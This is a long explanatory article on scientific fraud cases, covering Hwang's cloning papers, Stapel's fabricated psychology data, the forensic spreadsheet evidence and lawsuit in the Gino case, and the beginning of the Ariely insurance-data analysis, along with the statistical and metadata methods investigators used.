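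Schatten broke with Hwang before any of this was public. On 11 November he learned that at least one member of Hwang's staff had donated eggs, which Hwang had firmly denied to him three days earlier. He publicly ended the collaboration. His complaint then concerned only the eggs, but Hwang's most prominent foreign ally no longer trusted his word. Ten days later Roh Sung-il, the head of MizMedi and a co-author, admitted paying for eggs. PD Notebook broadcast its programme about the eggs on 22 November, and two days later Hwang confessed and resigned his official posts.

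Hwang's confession did not hurt his popularity. Many Koreans saw the programme as an attack on a national hero. All its sponsors withdrew and threatening calls flooded the switchboard, according to BioEdge. On 1 December MBC publicly challenged the data, but three days later it apologised for its reporters' tactics, including pressuring Hwang's former colleague Kim Sun-jong. MBC cancelled the episode containing the DNA evidence and suspended the show on 7 December.

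By then others were checking the paper independently of MBC. *Science* had published a large set of cell photographs and DNA traces online with the paper. Early on 5 December an anonymous user of BRIC, a Korean website for biologists, pointed out that photographs of supposedly different lines were duplicates, according to Heise's *Korean Cloning Hero Deconstructed Online*. Hwang told *Science* that four pictures had been duplicated by accident. The journal dated his message 4 December, but Seoul is 14 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so the dates do not show whether he wrote before or after the post.

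On 7 December another user showed that, for several lines, the DNA fingerprint traces from the stem cells and from the patient appeared identical, which was harder to dismiss as a misplaced picture. The same day, 30 professors at Seoul National University wrote to its president that they found much of the fingerprint data "inexplicable" and asked for an inquiry, according to the New York Times' *New Criticism Rages Over South Korean Cell Research* (2005). The university announced one a few days later, after Hwang had requested it himself. AsiaNews' *The journal "Science" investigates false claims of cloning "pioneer"* (2005) reported that forum users had also matched a photograph in the 2004 paper to one of an ordinary stem cell line in another journal, and that *Science* had begun reviewing the 2004 paper as well. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers*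 noted that the people who posted this evidence stayed anonymous even after Hwang's fall.

Schatten's second attempt to withdraw was over the data. On 10 December someone told him directly that most of the lines did not exist, and two days later he wrote to *Science* to start a retraction. The journal replied that an author could not remove his name on his own, and its editor said there was no reason to believe the data fraudulent, according to BioEd Online. On 15 December Roh said on television that Hwang had told him there were no cloned stem cells. MBC then broadcast the programme it had cancelled. Hwang and Schatten asked for a retraction the same week, just as the committee was starting work.

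The tip led to the DNA test, and the egg scandal prompted Hwang's main foreign collaborator to break with him, but public anger nearly stopped both from having any effect. The forum posts succeeded despite this anger because anyone could compare the pictures themselves without trusting MBC or an informant.

### Hwang, Kim Sun-jong and Schatten

Hwang's laboratory made the embryos, and MizMedi developed them into stem cell lines, with much of that work done by Kim Sun-jong, a MizMedi biologist. This arrangement allowed each side to blame the other. On 16 December Hwang accused Kim of replacing cloned cells with the hospital's own. At a press conference on 12 January he apologised for failing to check his researchers' data but claimed that the hospital had deceived him, Progress Educational Trust reported. Roh replied that Hwang had pressured a junior scientist into faking the data.

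The committee did not settle whether anyone had switched cells. It concluded that a switch "cannot undo the fabrication of DNA fingerprinting data" and could not account for NT-1, which came from an unfertilised egg. The Pittsburgh investigators noticed that witnesses who described extensive fakery still vouched for lines 2 and 3, which turned out not to exist either. This supports part of Hwang's story, since some people in the group may have believed those two lines were real.

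Seoul prosecutors, who had wider powers than the university, reported in May 2006 that both accusations were partly true. They concluded that Kim had secretly added MizMedi cells from fertilised embryos to the cultures. They also found that Hwang did not know this and wrongly believed two of the cell lines were genuine, but that he had directed the fabrication of data for the other nine lines in the 2005 paper.

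Schatten's position was much like Batlogg's at Bell Labs. He wrote every draft of the 2005 paper but produced none of the data. When Hwang told him about the contamination in mid-January, he accepted that it was a minor nuisance and didn't work out what it meant for a paper due in March. He stated in his covering letter to *Science* that all 25 authors had read and approved the manuscript, when probably only a few had. He had also accepted $40,000 in honoraria from Hwang within 15 months. The University of Pittsburgh found that he had probably not fabricated anything or known that others had, but that he had "shirked" his responsibilities. It called this research misbehavior, a lesser finding than misconduct.

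### The criminal verdicts

EBSCO's *Scientist Is Indicted for Faking His Research on Creating Stem Cells* records that prosecutors indicted Hwang on 12 May 2006 for fraud, embezzlement and breaking South Korea's bioethics law. The fraud charge concerned two billion won, about $2 million, that a company and an agricultural federation had given him after the fabricated results. The embezzlement charge covered research money that he had allegedly spent on himself and on buying eggs. The bioethics charge concerned payments to 25 women for eggs in the first eight months of 2005. Earlier payments were not illegal because the law took effect in January 2005.

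On 26 October 2009 the Seoul Central District Court convicted Hwang of embezzlement and the bioethics violations, acquitted him of fraud, and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence. An appeal court cut the sentence by six months in December 2010, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 2014. The fraud charge was that he had obtained money by deception. No court tried him for the fabrication itself, so the acquittal did not clear his papers.

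## Stapel: what three university committees found

Before any committee had met, Diederik Stapel admitted inventing his data, whereas Hwang and the hospital he worked with blamed each other for the false data in their case. Stapel studied how small cues in people's surroundings affect what they think and do. He had reported that wine glasses improve table manners and that messy places encourage discrimination (*Black hole at heart of star's collapse*, Times Higher Education, 2011). He worked at the University of Amsterdam in the 1990s, at Groningen from 2000 and at Tilburg from 2006, where he became dean of his faculty and taught his department's course on research ethics.

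### The confrontation

Three young researchers took their suspicions to their head of department, Marcel Zeelenberg, who told Tilburg's rector, Philip Eijlander, on Saturday 27 August 2011. Eijlander questioned Stapel several times over the following week. In Univers' *Rector Eijlander about the Stapel affair*, he recounts that Stapel first said he worked "in an unorthodox way" and pushed the limits. Eijlander found this answer weak and gave Stapel 24 hours to take him to the school, introduce him to the people who had taken part and explain his last two studies in detail. Stapel called in sick, then admitted on Tuesday 6 September that he had been working with fake data. The university announced this the next day but did not specify which publications were affected, according to Retraction Watch's *Dutch university investigating psych researcher Stapel for data fraud* (2011).

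Stapel could have invented more data to answer questions about his results, but he could not produce pupils who remembered his experiment. The Groningen investigators later also had trouble finding the people he had supposedly studied. Some of the schools or groups of participants did not exist, or nobody could trace them afterwards, according to the Levelt Committee's *Interim-rapportage inzake door Prof. Dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (2011), which includes Groningen's early findings. A group that nobody can trace years later is much weaker evidence of fabrication than a school that never existed, since honest researchers lose track of participants too.

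### How Stapel supplied the data

Most of the fraud at Tilburg followed one routine, which the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees reconstructed from interviews. Stapel and a collaborator, usually a student or a junior researcher, developed a theory and designed an experiment to test it. This work was real and could take months. The collaborator then prepared the instructions, the questionnaires and any props, and often a table of the expected results, and loaded everything into Stapel's car so that he could take it to a school.

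Stapel said that he had excellent contacts at many schools and that he repaid them with lectures and gifts of computers and projectors. In fact he dumped the study materials, including chocolate bars meant for one experiment, in a rubbish container. Then he sat at his computer with a blank questionnaire and made up a data file. A few weeks later the collaborator received the file, or sometimes only finished tables of averages and test results, and could start writing.

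Several doctoral students asked to run the experiment themselves or at least to watch. Stapel told them their time was better spent on analysis and writing, and that the schools would deal only with him. He rarely named a school, but he described its location and curriculum in enough detail for people to check online, and some did. When collaborators asked for the completed questionnaires, he said the schools had already entered the answers into a computer and nobody had room to store the paper. If they kept asking, he treated it as a lack of trust. He accused one young researcher at Groningen, who insisted on seeing the raw data, of doubting the abilities of a renowned professor.

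These excuses worked partly because Stapel dealt with each collaborator separately. A student who had only worked with him had no reason to find the arrangement odd, and senior colleagues were used to dividing up the work. Thesis examiners read that "we" had collected the data and assumed this included the student. Stapel also used the distance between his two universities, Tilburg and Groningen, telling people at each that he could run a study at the other.

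Stapel invented some data sets entirely and altered real data in others. In some studies, participants filled in questionnaires, and a student assistant typed up the answers and sent the file to Stapel. He changed it before passing it on to the doctoral student. The committees obtained both versions of some of these files, so they could see what he had altered. At least once, after comments from a journal, he took back a data set and returned it with about ten extra observations, which made the results support every hypothesis. He also offered colleagues fabricated data sets that fit their current work, claiming they were old and unused.

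### How the committees judged 137 publications

The three universities each appointed a committee, chaired by Willem Levelt at Tilburg, Ed Noort at Groningen and Pieter Drenth at Amsterdam. The committees divided the publications by date, except that each doctoral thesis and the articles based on it went to the university that had awarded the degree. Statisticians analysed the papers and the surviving data, and the committees compared the statisticians' findings with questionnaires, emails and the co-authors' accounts.

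The committees counted three things as fraud: making up, altering or adding to data; inventing or altering the results of an analysis; and misdescribing an experiment on crucial points. They classed an experimental publication as fraudulent if at least one of its studies was, so some of the 55 fraudulent publications may also contain genuine experiments. They judged purely theoretical pieces by how far the conclusions depended on fraudulent papers.

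The committees declared fraud established only if there was no reasonable doubt. This was a stricter standard than at Bell Labs, where the panel only had to find misconduct more likely than not. If neither data nor research materials survived, a committee would conclude at most that there was "evidence of fraud".

| Committee | Publications assigned | Articles with surviving data | Fraud established | Evidence of fraud | Theses containing fraud |
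|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilburg (Levelt) | 54 | 38 of 46 checked | 34 | Category not used | 3 of 5 |
| Groningen (Noort) | 51 | 29 of 45 checked | 21 | 3 | 7 of 13 |
| Amsterdam (Drenth) | 32 | 0 of 32 checked | 0 | 7 | None supervised there |
| Total | 137 | 67 of 123 checked | 55 | 10 | 10 of 18 |

Even the surviving data were usually files of coded scores rather than raw data. The Tilburg committee had the completed questionnaires for only two articles.

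The number of affected articles rose considerably during the investigation. The University of Groningen's *Diederik Stapel Report* (2011) mentions at least 30 in October 2011, 13 months before the final count. The paper on messy surroundings, published in *Science* in April 2011, was a late addition. An early *Scientific American* news report had noted that the investigation had not identified it as fraudulent.

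### Signs of invention in the numbers

Copied answers were among the most direct evidence of fabrication. They are scattered and hard to notice in a file sorted by participant number, but they appeared next to each other when the statisticians sorted the rows by score. In one article, several supposedly independent repeats of an experiment had the same average to four decimal places.

Other signs only justified a closer look. People who fill in questionnaires by hand nearly always skip something, so a file without gaps is suspicious. Very large effects are suspicious too. Psychologists often measure an effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Tilburg master's students collected 158 such values from two journals in which Stapel often published, and the average was 0.69. They also found that the experiments explained 22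 per cent of the variation in the outcome on average, but several of Stapel's publications reported 85 or even 95 per cent. With two equal groups, the explained share is d²/(d² + 4), so 85 per cent requires a d of about 4.8. A large effect could not prove fabrication by itself, because leaving out participants whose results do not fit the hypothesis also inflates effects.

Inventing data two columns at a time also tends to produce implausible relationships among three or more columns. Suppose an experimenter frightens one group, then measures everyone's fear and, after that, their behaviour. If the treatment affects behaviour only through fear, its effect on behaviour equals its effect on fear multiplied by the effect of fear on behaviour. Standardised effects of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, give 0.3. People who are equally afraid should also behave alike, whichever group they were in. Someone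 who invents high behaviour scores for one group will probably miss these relationships, and the treatment may seem to affect behaviour more than it affects fear. Real data can show this pattern too, for instance if the treatment also works in some other way, so the committees took it as a reason to investigate further.

Some checks needed only the published article. On a scale from 1 to 7 with an average of 4, the standard deviation can be at most about 3, and only if half the participants answer 1 and the other half 7. The statisticians could tell from figures like these that every score in one data set was at one end of the scale or the other. Another article reported 24 tests for which the authors had predicted no difference between two groups, and the F statistic was below 1 in all 24. Even if the groups really did not differ, F would be below 1 only about 68 per cent of the time, so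 the chance of this happening in 24 independent tests is 0.68²⁴, or about 1 in 10,000.

The committees asked co-authors about discrepancies before concluding that data were false. Most of the discrepancies had a good explanation or resulted from carelessness or poor reporting. The committees acknowledged that these checks worked because Stapel had filled in his files crudely, and that a fabricator with better statistical methods could have avoided many of the signs of fabrication.

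### Starting from a confession

In September 2011 Stapel went through a list of his publications since 1994 and marked those that, as far as he remembered, used invented data. At first he said he was too ill to do the same for a second list, mostly of book chapters and forthcoming articles, but he returned it in December, warning that it might be incomplete.

The committees considered Stapel's admission almost enough to declare a paper fraudulent, but they still examined every paper. He was unsure about several and could have marked a sound paper as fraudulent or missed a fraudulent one. The committees also had to find out whether anyone had helped him. When the evidence pointed to fraud in papers he had not marked, they asked him again. Co-authors' comments changed some provisional verdicts, but Stapel's comments never changed a final verdict.

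Stapel's confession was most useful for establishing who had falsified the data. Because he admitted fabricating data, the committees did not have to infer his role solely from the fact that the files had passed through his hands. He was much less helpful about how he had done it, telling the Tilburg committee that he had no system and had changed things quickly because he did not really want to know about it himself.

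The investigators knew from the start that they were examining a fabricator's work, so their results do not show how well their checks would work on a researcher not already known to have fabricated data. Apart from the survey of effect sizes, they reported no comparison with other researchers' papers. It is therefore unclear how often honest work would have raised the same suspicions, or how many of the 55 publications they would have identified without Stapel's lists. They reported neither established fraud nor evidence of it in 72 other publications, but they did not certify these as genuine, saying only that they had been unable to establish fraud. They criticised the research culture around Stapel but declined to draw conclusions about social psychology as a whole from his papers.

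### Papers whose data were gone

The Amsterdam committee had no data or research materials for any of the 32 publications it examined. The Levelt Committee explained that researchers had destroyed the data in line with the Dutch code of conduct, so their absence was not itself suspicious. But without the data, nobody could look for copied rows or check whether the published averages matched the scores.

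The Amsterdam committee therefore used the published figures to rate how likely fraud was in each article, and reported "evidence of fraud" where the signs were "fairly strong" or "strong". The Groningen committee rated 17 articles the same way but required "strong" signs. The total of 10 therefore combines two thresholds, and Groningen might have found more than its three cases by Amsterdam's standard. The Amsterdam committee stressed that its verdicts were statements of high statistical probability, not legal proof. Stapel admitted through his lawyer that he had been careless in those years and had shown data in their best light, but said that, as far as he could remember, he had not committed fraud in Amsterdam.

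His own doctoral thesis, from 1997, remained unresolved for the same reason. In 2011 the Amsterdam committee could not demonstrate fraud in it. By the final report, the committee's statistical analysis had found strong indications of fraud in two chapters, but Stapel had already given back his doctorate, so the university no longer had to decide whether it could revoke it.

The missing data also affect the date of the earliest proven fraud, 2004. There is evidence of fraud in a Groningen paper from 2001 and in the Amsterdam papers from 1996 onwards. Because no data survive from the Amsterdam papers, fraud in them could not have been proven under the stricter standard even if Stapel had invented every number. Journals also retracted papers in which fraud had not been proven, and Retraction Watch had counted 58 retractions in total by December 2015.

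### Who was responsible

Levelt and his fellow chairs counted 70 co-authors. The committees found no sign that any of them had knowingly taken part in the fabrication, and the University of Groningen called Stapel "fully and solely responsible" for it. In 2011 the Tilburg committee had also found no sign that co-authors could or should have known about it. In the final report, however, the Tilburg and Groningen committees thought that some co-authors should have been more critical, for example when copied data were visible in the published tables. Separately from the fabrication, the Tilburg committee gave the rector the names of a few people who had seriously violated scientific standards.

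The doctoral students kept their degrees because the committees found that none of them had known the data were invented or was to blame for not knowing. In two of the Tilburg theses, every chapter depended on invented data. The students had also run their own experiments and collected real data, but those studies never led to publications because the results were much less interesting than the ones Stapel gave them.

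## Gino: what comparing data files showed

Francesca Gino, who studied dishonesty at Harvard Business School, denies inventing or altering any data, whereas Stapel told his investigators which data he had invented. The evidence about her papers comes mainly from comparing versions of the same data file. Such comparisons can show exactly what changed, but seldom who changed it. Gino disputes both the comparisons and Harvard's conclusion that she was responsible.

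### What a spreadsheet keeps besides its numbers

Row order is the simplest clue. In a file sorted by participant number, a number out of sequence suggests that someone moved the row or changed the number after sorting.

An Excel spreadsheet also keeps records that its user never sees. The file is a compressed bundle of smaller files, and one of these, calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. Uri, Joe and Leif explain in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) that a formula keeps its place in this list even when someone moves its row. If rows 2 to 11 each contain a formula and someone drags row 7 down to row 12, the list still places row 12 between rows 6 and 8, which shows where the row came from.

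Excel also records who created a file, who last saved it, and when. The names come from the computer's settings, so they identify a user account, not necessarily the person at the keyboard. People can also change the dates.

### The out-of-order rows in the 2012 paper

Data Colada sent Harvard an 18-page report on four of Gino's papers in autumn 2021, after working with a group of anonymous researchers, one of whom later identified herself as Zoé Ziani. In June 2023, Data Colada published an expanded version as four blog posts.

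One of the four papers was the 2012 article on honesty pledges. Its insurance data came through Ariely, while Gino's part was a laboratory experiment at the University of North Carolina in 2010. Uri and colleagues state that she was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the experiment's data. The 101 participants had five minutes to solve 20 maths puzzles, with a dollar offered for each one solved. They counted their own correct answers and threw away their worksheets, not knowing that each sheet had an identifier that let the experimenters check their count. Then they filled in a mock tax form, on which they also claimed travel expenses. Some signed the form at the top, some signed at the bottom, and a control group did not sign.

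The paper reported that signing at the top reduced the share of people who exaggerated their scores from 79 to 37 per cent, and the average expense claim from $9.62 to $5.27.

The data had been on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research files, since 2020. Someone had sorted them by group and then by participant number, but eight rows broke the pattern. Participant 49 appeared twice, with the same age, sex and university subject. Six neighbouring rows had numbers out of sequence, and no way of sorting the file would produce that order. The calculation order suggested where those six rows had been before:

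| Row | Group in the posted file | Place in the calculation order | Apparent original group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | Signed at top | Between rows 17 and 18 | Control |
| 68 | Signed at top | Between rows 74 and 75 | Signed at bottom |
| 69 | Signed at top | Just before row 34 | Control |
| 70 | Signed at bottom | Between rows 3 and 4 | Control |
| 71 | Signed at bottom | Between rows 99 and 100 | Signed at bottom |
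| 72 | Signed at bottom | Between rows 17 and 18 | Control |

Row 70 is the easiest to follow. It belongs to participant 7 and would fit between rows 3 and 4, which belong to participants 3 and 10. Row 71 seems to have moved without changing group, which would not have helped the hypothesis. Uri and colleagues acknowledge that whoever moved it may have made a mistake, or that they themselves may have misunderstood the record.

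The bloggers then looked at how these eight participants had answered. Among them, the difference in expenses between the top and bottom groups gave a t statistic of 21.92. This statistic divides a difference by its expected random error, and with eight people anything above about 2.4 counts as significant. All eight answers were among the most extreme in their group, and all were in the predicted direction. The bloggers had picked the rows for their order, not their answers, so this was a separate test. Rows misplaced by accident should have contained ordinary answers.

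Gino replied that she had no motive to move the rows. In a passage that Replication Index (2023) quotes, she pointed out that the study's findings hold without the suspicious observations. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), in *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5*, use a die to show why deleting altered data does not remove the bias. Imagine someone who rolls a die many times and records every six as a one. The true average is 3.5, but the recorded average is about 2.7. Deleting the altered rolls raises it only to 3, because the sixes are still missing. Similarly, deleting the data of people who were moved between groups does not return them to their original groups.

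### What Harvard's earlier files confirmed

Harvard had earlier versions of the data, which the bloggers had never seen, and hired a forensic firm to compare them with the published versions. Extracts from the firm's report became public when Gino sued Harvard and attached the university's retraction requests to her complaint.

For the 2012 experiment, the firm compared the published data with a file from the research assistant who had helped run it. The firm could match 90 of the 101 published rows by participant number and group. The eight participant numbers the bloggers had flagged, including one from another out-of-order row in the control group, were all among the 11 unmatched rows. If the bloggers had picked eight at random, the chance of this would have been C(11,8)/C(101,8), or less than one in a billion. Participant 91, from row 71, was one of the eight. The bloggers had therefore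 identified the right row from the calculation order, but the order did not show every change to it.

The assistant's file also helped to distinguish tampering from an honest mistake. In the published data, the participant numbers 13 and 49 each appeared twice. The two participants numbered 13 had different ages and university subjects, and the bloggers had treated that duplicate as a probable typing error. The assistant's file had the same duplicate, but only one participant numbered 49.

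The firm found unexplained changes in 52 per cent of the responses. Many values in the bottom-signing group were higher than in the assistant's file, and many in the top-signing group were lower. The changes affected far more rows than the flagged ones, but Gino's argument about motive depends on the flagged rows being the only ones in question.

The 2015 paper reported that students wanted cleaning products more after arguing against their own beliefs. Data Colada noticed that 20 participants had given "Harvard" as their year of study, all within 35 rows of each other, and suspected tampering. The original survey file contained 24 such answers, so the odd answer did not originate in the published spreadsheet. But according to Data Colada's reading of the court exhibit, eight of the 20 rows had altered values. Another 25 published rows, which strongly supported the hypothesis, matched nothing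 in the survey files. In the original data the effect disappeared, with p-values above 0.86.

The 2014 paper reported that people who cheated at guessing coin tosses were more creative afterwards. One measure of creativity was how many uses they could think of for a newspaper. The Data Colada bloggers found that the file was sorted by this score, except that 13 of the 43 cheaters were out of order. In a sorted file, the scores on either side of an altered one suggest its original value. If a 12 sits between two 5s, it was probably a 5. The extracts from the firm's report do not cover this measure, so they neither confirm nor refute the bloggers' reconstruction.

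In the 2014 data, the firm also found an earlier spreadsheet in which someone had highlighted certain cells in grey. Those cells had different values in the published version. Zeros had become ones in the column showing whether participants claimed to have guessed correctly. According to the files' properties, Gino had created and last saved both versions, which connects the changes to her more directly than anything in the 2012 file does. Joe and colleagues write that someone using her computer altered the values, and that the files' author, whom Harvard's report names as Gino, seems to have selected, highlighted and then changed them.

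*Psychological Science* published both the 2014 and the 2015 papers. Fortune (2023) reported that in one of the journal's retraction notices, Gino's lawyers accepted that retraction was necessary but denied any discrepancy with the original data, because "there is no original data available". The objection has some merit for the 2014 paper, since the firm had earlier spreadsheets but not the survey platform's own records, and those spreadsheets may contain errors. But such errors would not explain why someone had marked the same cells that later changed.

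### The 2020 study: 599 participants in two files

The most complete comparison concerns a 2020 paper on professional networking. The researchers asked 599 people to write about their duties, their hopes or what they had done the day before. The participants then read about a networking event and described in a few words how it made them feel. They also rated how dirty, inauthentic or otherwise impure they felt, using seven scales from 1 to 7. The paper reported that the duties group felt the most impure and the hopes group the least.

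The bloggers had only the posted file when they first examined this study. In the duties group, suspiciously few people had answered 1 to every item, and suspiciously many had answered all 2s or all 3s. In the hopes group, too many had answered all 1s. The bloggers inferred that someone had raised low ratings in the duties group and lowered high ones in the hopes group.

Harvard's investigators obtained the original file from Gino's account on Qualtrics, an online survey service. The forensic firm noted that, according to Harvard, Gino had identified the file and its location. The file had no participant numbers, but each participant had written a short essay, so the firm could match the rows by their text. It found altered answers in 168 rows. In 104 of these, the impurity ratings had changed. The other 64 differed only in how much participants said they intended to network.

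Data Colada used the firm's tables to reconstruct the original data, which did not show the effect reported from the posted file. In the duties group, 58 people had gone from all 1s to all 2s, 18 had gone from all 1s to all 3s, and 12 more had higher ratings. In the hopes group, 16 people had much lower ratings, including participant 200, whose average fell from 4.1 to 2. These changes account for all 104 rows, so nobody had altered the control group's impurity ratings.

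All 88 ratings that rose were in the duties group, and all 16 that fell were in the hopes group. If the hopes group's 16 changes were picked at random from the 104, the chance of getting exactly the 16 falls would be about 1 in 2.7 × 10¹⁸. Mistakes unrelated to the hypothesis would practically never divide like this. The fact that most ratings rose proves little by itself, because the ratings of someone who answers all 1s can only go up.

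As her main explanation, Gino suggested that the posted data might be genuine and that someone with access to her Qualtrics account had altered the survey records after publication, perhaps to hurt her. This would explain why the files differ, and it is testable. If the posted data were genuine, participants' words should match their posted ratings better than those in Qualtrics.

Participant 538 wrote that the event made her feel "dirty", but her impurity ratings were all 1s in the posted file and all 7s in the original. The bloggers had asked other people to rate how positive or negative the participants' words were. Across the 104 altered rows, higher impurity ratings in the original file went with more negative words, as one would expect, while higher ratings in the posted file went with more positive words. In her lawsuit, Gino objected that rating the words was subjective and had nothing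 to do with the study's hypothesis. But if the word ratings were useless, they should not have matched the original answers so well. An intruder who altered the original file would have had to turn hundreds of nonsensical answers into sensible ones while also removing the effect.

This makes it very likely that the posted file is the altered one, but it does not show who altered it. Gino also suggested that a research assistant might have made honest errors while cleaning the data. The number and direction of the changes make that implausible, but they do not rule out that somebody else made them deliberately. According to Chavez and Devine Guzmán, Gino says that Harvard's finding against her on this study relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disagreed with.

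### The Harvard committee and Gino's objections

Harvard notified Gino of the allegations in October 2021. In *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino*, Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023) found that she had committed misconduct on all five allegations they examined, one by a split decision. Like the Bell Labs panel, they required a preponderance of the evidence. They wrote in their summary that she committed the misconduct "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly", without choosing among the three.

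Two of the three committee members had also conducted the preliminary inquiry. They interviewed Gino in February 2022 and concluded that neither her interview nor her written reply explained the discrepancies. She corrected one of their findings, a mismatch in the number of participants, by pointing out that they had looked up the figure for a different study. The committee agreed that there was no anomaly.

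Gino's objections to the procedure are separate from whether the data are false. Harvard Business School adopted an interim misconduct policy in August 2021, as it began looking into her work, and she alleges that the school made the policy for her case. *A Harvard professor raking in over $1 million a year* (Shin, 2023) reports that her lawyer accused the university of "complete and utter disregard for evidence, due process and confidentiality" and of treating her unfairly as a woman. Gary Pisano, a professor and former associate dean at the school, has supported her case. The bloggers normally invite authors to respond before publishing, but they did not ask Gino for comment. They explained that Harvard had presumably already vetted their claims and that the matter was starting to circulate publicly.

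Gino also rejects the idea that her experiments always worked. In *New Yorker Rebuttal*, her reply to a magazine profile, she says she walked away from many studies that failed. She says she gave the reporter names of co-authors who could confirm this and that, as far as she knows, he never followed up.

### The t-shirt experiment

The fifth paper came under suspicion because a co-author, the organisational psychologist Adam Grant, approached Data Colada about the integrity of the data from his work with Gino. He gave them her data file for *Reversing the Extraverted Leadership Advantage*, a 2011 paper by Grant, Gino and Hofmann, and then an earlier file from a research assistant. The paper had proposed that groups with extraverted leaders do better when the other members are passive and worse when they are proactive.

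To test this, the researchers gave small teams ten minutes to fold as many t-shirts as they could. One member played an extraverted or introverted leader, and one or two actors behaved actively or passively. The research assistant counted the shirts. Joe and colleagues compared the counts for the 159 participants who appear in both files. The counts were identical for 130 participants and different for 29, or 18 per cent.

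As the assistant warned, some differences could be innocent corrections of mistakes in the earlier file. But honest corrections should not favour the hypothesis. A higher count supports it in teams with an extraverted leader and passive followers, or an introverted leader and active followers, and a lower count supports it in the other teams.

A sign test counts how many changes went the predicted way and ignores their size. If each of 29 changes were equally likely to go either way, about 14 or 15 would go the predicted way. The chance of 20 or more doing so is about 3 per cent, of 25 or more about 1 in 19,000, and of 27 or more about 1 in 1.2 million. Joe and colleagues concluded that random imperfections in the assistant's file "won't come close to explaining" their results. But the sign test assumes that the changes are independent. If someone corrected the counts for a whole team at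 once, several could move together, making a lopsided split more likely than these odds imply.

The later file's properties list "Francesca Gino" as its creator and 20 April 2010, about two weeks after the last session, as its creation date. This shows whose account created the file but not who typed each number. Participants had also reported their own shirt counts in a follow-up survey, which would allow an independent check, but neither the bloggers nor Gino's co-authors have the original survey file.

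The comparison also turned up a statistical problem unrelated to tampering. The paper's test of leadership among passive teams did not account for some teams having fewer members. Correcting for this raises the p-value from 0.021 to 0.176, so the result is no longer significant.

### The file Gino offered in her defence

On 1 October 2023, Gino announced on her website that she had found a spreadsheet completely matching the published results. She concluded that Harvard had investigated the wrong data. If the file had existed all along, it would have undermined the comparison with earlier files. Harvard replied that she had fabricated it and put it on her laptop.

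*Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes the analysis by Julian Ackert, a forensic expert Harvard hired. The university had copied Gino's work laptop in autumn 2021 and again in 2024. Only the 2024 copy contained the disputed file. The 2021 copy had a file with the same name in the same folder, but its contents were different.

The disputed file had two last-modified dates. The one inside the spreadsheet was 23 September 2023, eight days before Gino's announcement. That date alone would not be suspicious, since she might have opened an old file and saved it. But the date in macOS, the laptop's operating system, was 17 July 2010. Simonsohn explains that saving a spreadsheet updates both dates, while copying it updates only the macOS date. The macOS date can therefore be later than the one inside the spreadsheet but should never be earlier. Ackert concluded that someone had manually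 backdated the file.

According to the laptop's activity log, someone opened the computer at 5:31 p.m. on 23 September 2023 and plugged in a USB drive a minute later. Eighteen seconds after that, the file had replaced the older one on the laptop. Someone using the account name "Gino, Francesca" had last saved the file, while the work laptop's account was "Francesca Gino". Ackert believes the "Gino, Francesca" account belonged to a personal laptop that Gino bought in 2023.

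Gino took the announcement down but has not withdrawn her claims about the file. Ackert worked for Harvard, and Simonsohn was a defendant in Gino's lawsuit until a judge dismissed the claims against him and his colleagues. No court has ruled on whether the file is false. The dates are strong evidence that someone tried to make it look older than its last save, but they do not show where its numbers came from. Even if Gino fabricated this file in 2023, that would not prove she altered the research data years earlier.

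### Gino v. Harvard

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025. On 2 November 2026 Judge Myong J. Joun granted the university summary judgment on all eight of her claims, meaning that he found none of them needed a trial. The claims included breach of contract and sex discrimination, according to *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino's Tenure Case* (Flaherty, 2026). The ruling cancelled a trial due to begin on 7 December.

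Joun ruled on whether Harvard was entitled to act as it did, not on whether Gino had committed research misconduct. He found that the university's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", Chavez reports. He wrote that the timing of the interim policy deserved scrutiny but did not prove Harvard had aimed it at her. On discrimination, he found that the two men she compared herself with had faced materially different allegations.

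Later in November Gino asked Joun to reconsider only the contract claim. Her lawyers argue that he applied a legal standard neither side had proposed and that it was too deferential to Harvard, whose own rules require "clear and convincing evidence" of misconduct. They also accuse the university of presenting false testimony to the committee that heard her tenure case. If Joun refuses, they want him to refer the question to Massachusetts's highest court or allow an immediate appeal.

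As of early December 2026, the court had not entered a final judgment. Harvard's counterclaim, which alleges that Gino defamed the university and gave it a falsified data set, was still pending. Harvard's request for sanctions over evidence it says she concealed or destroyed was also pending, and Chavez and Devine Guzmán expect the court to hold a hearing on that request.

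## Ariely: fabricated data that passed through several hands

Harvard's investigators could compare Gino's published data with earlier files, but nobody has published an untampered version of the data behind Dan Ariely's two retracted papers. Most of the evidence that the data are false therefore comes from patterns within the files. Ariely agrees that neither data set can be trusted. He denies fabricating the first and says he does not know what happened to the second.

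### The car-insurance data

The 2012 honesty paper, which Ariely wrote with Gino, Nina Mazar, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman, included a field experiment with customers of an American car insurer. On a company form, 13,488 policyholders reported the current odometer readings of up to four cars. Lower mileage can mean a lower premium, so customers had a reason to understate it. Some signed a promise to be truthful at the top of the form and others at the bottom. The researchers estimated how far each car had been driven by subtracting an earlier reading in the company's records from the new one. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 miles more, or 10 per cent, which the researchers took as a sign that they had lied less.

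The data became public in 2020, when the authors posted them with a failed replication of the paper's laboratory work. By then they had noticed that the two groups differed before anyone signed anything. A statistical re-analysis, *Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024), gives average earlier readings of 75,034 miles for the people who signed at the bottom and 59,693 for those who signed at the top. With roughly 6,700 customers in each group, random assignment would rarely produce a gap of more than 2,000 miles. The original authors suggested that the randomisation had failed, which can happen without dishonesty.

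A group of anonymous researchers then downloaded the file and found problems that a failed randomisation could not explain. Data Colada published the evidence with them in August 2021. The clearest problem was the distribution of miles driven. Most people drive a moderate distance and a few drive a lot, so a chart of real mileage has a hump and a long tail. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. An even spread of 13,488 customers over that range would put about 1,349 in each band of 5,000 miles. For the first car on each policy, the file has 1,313 customers between 40,000 and 45,000 miles, 1,339 between 45,000 and 50,000, and none above 50,000.

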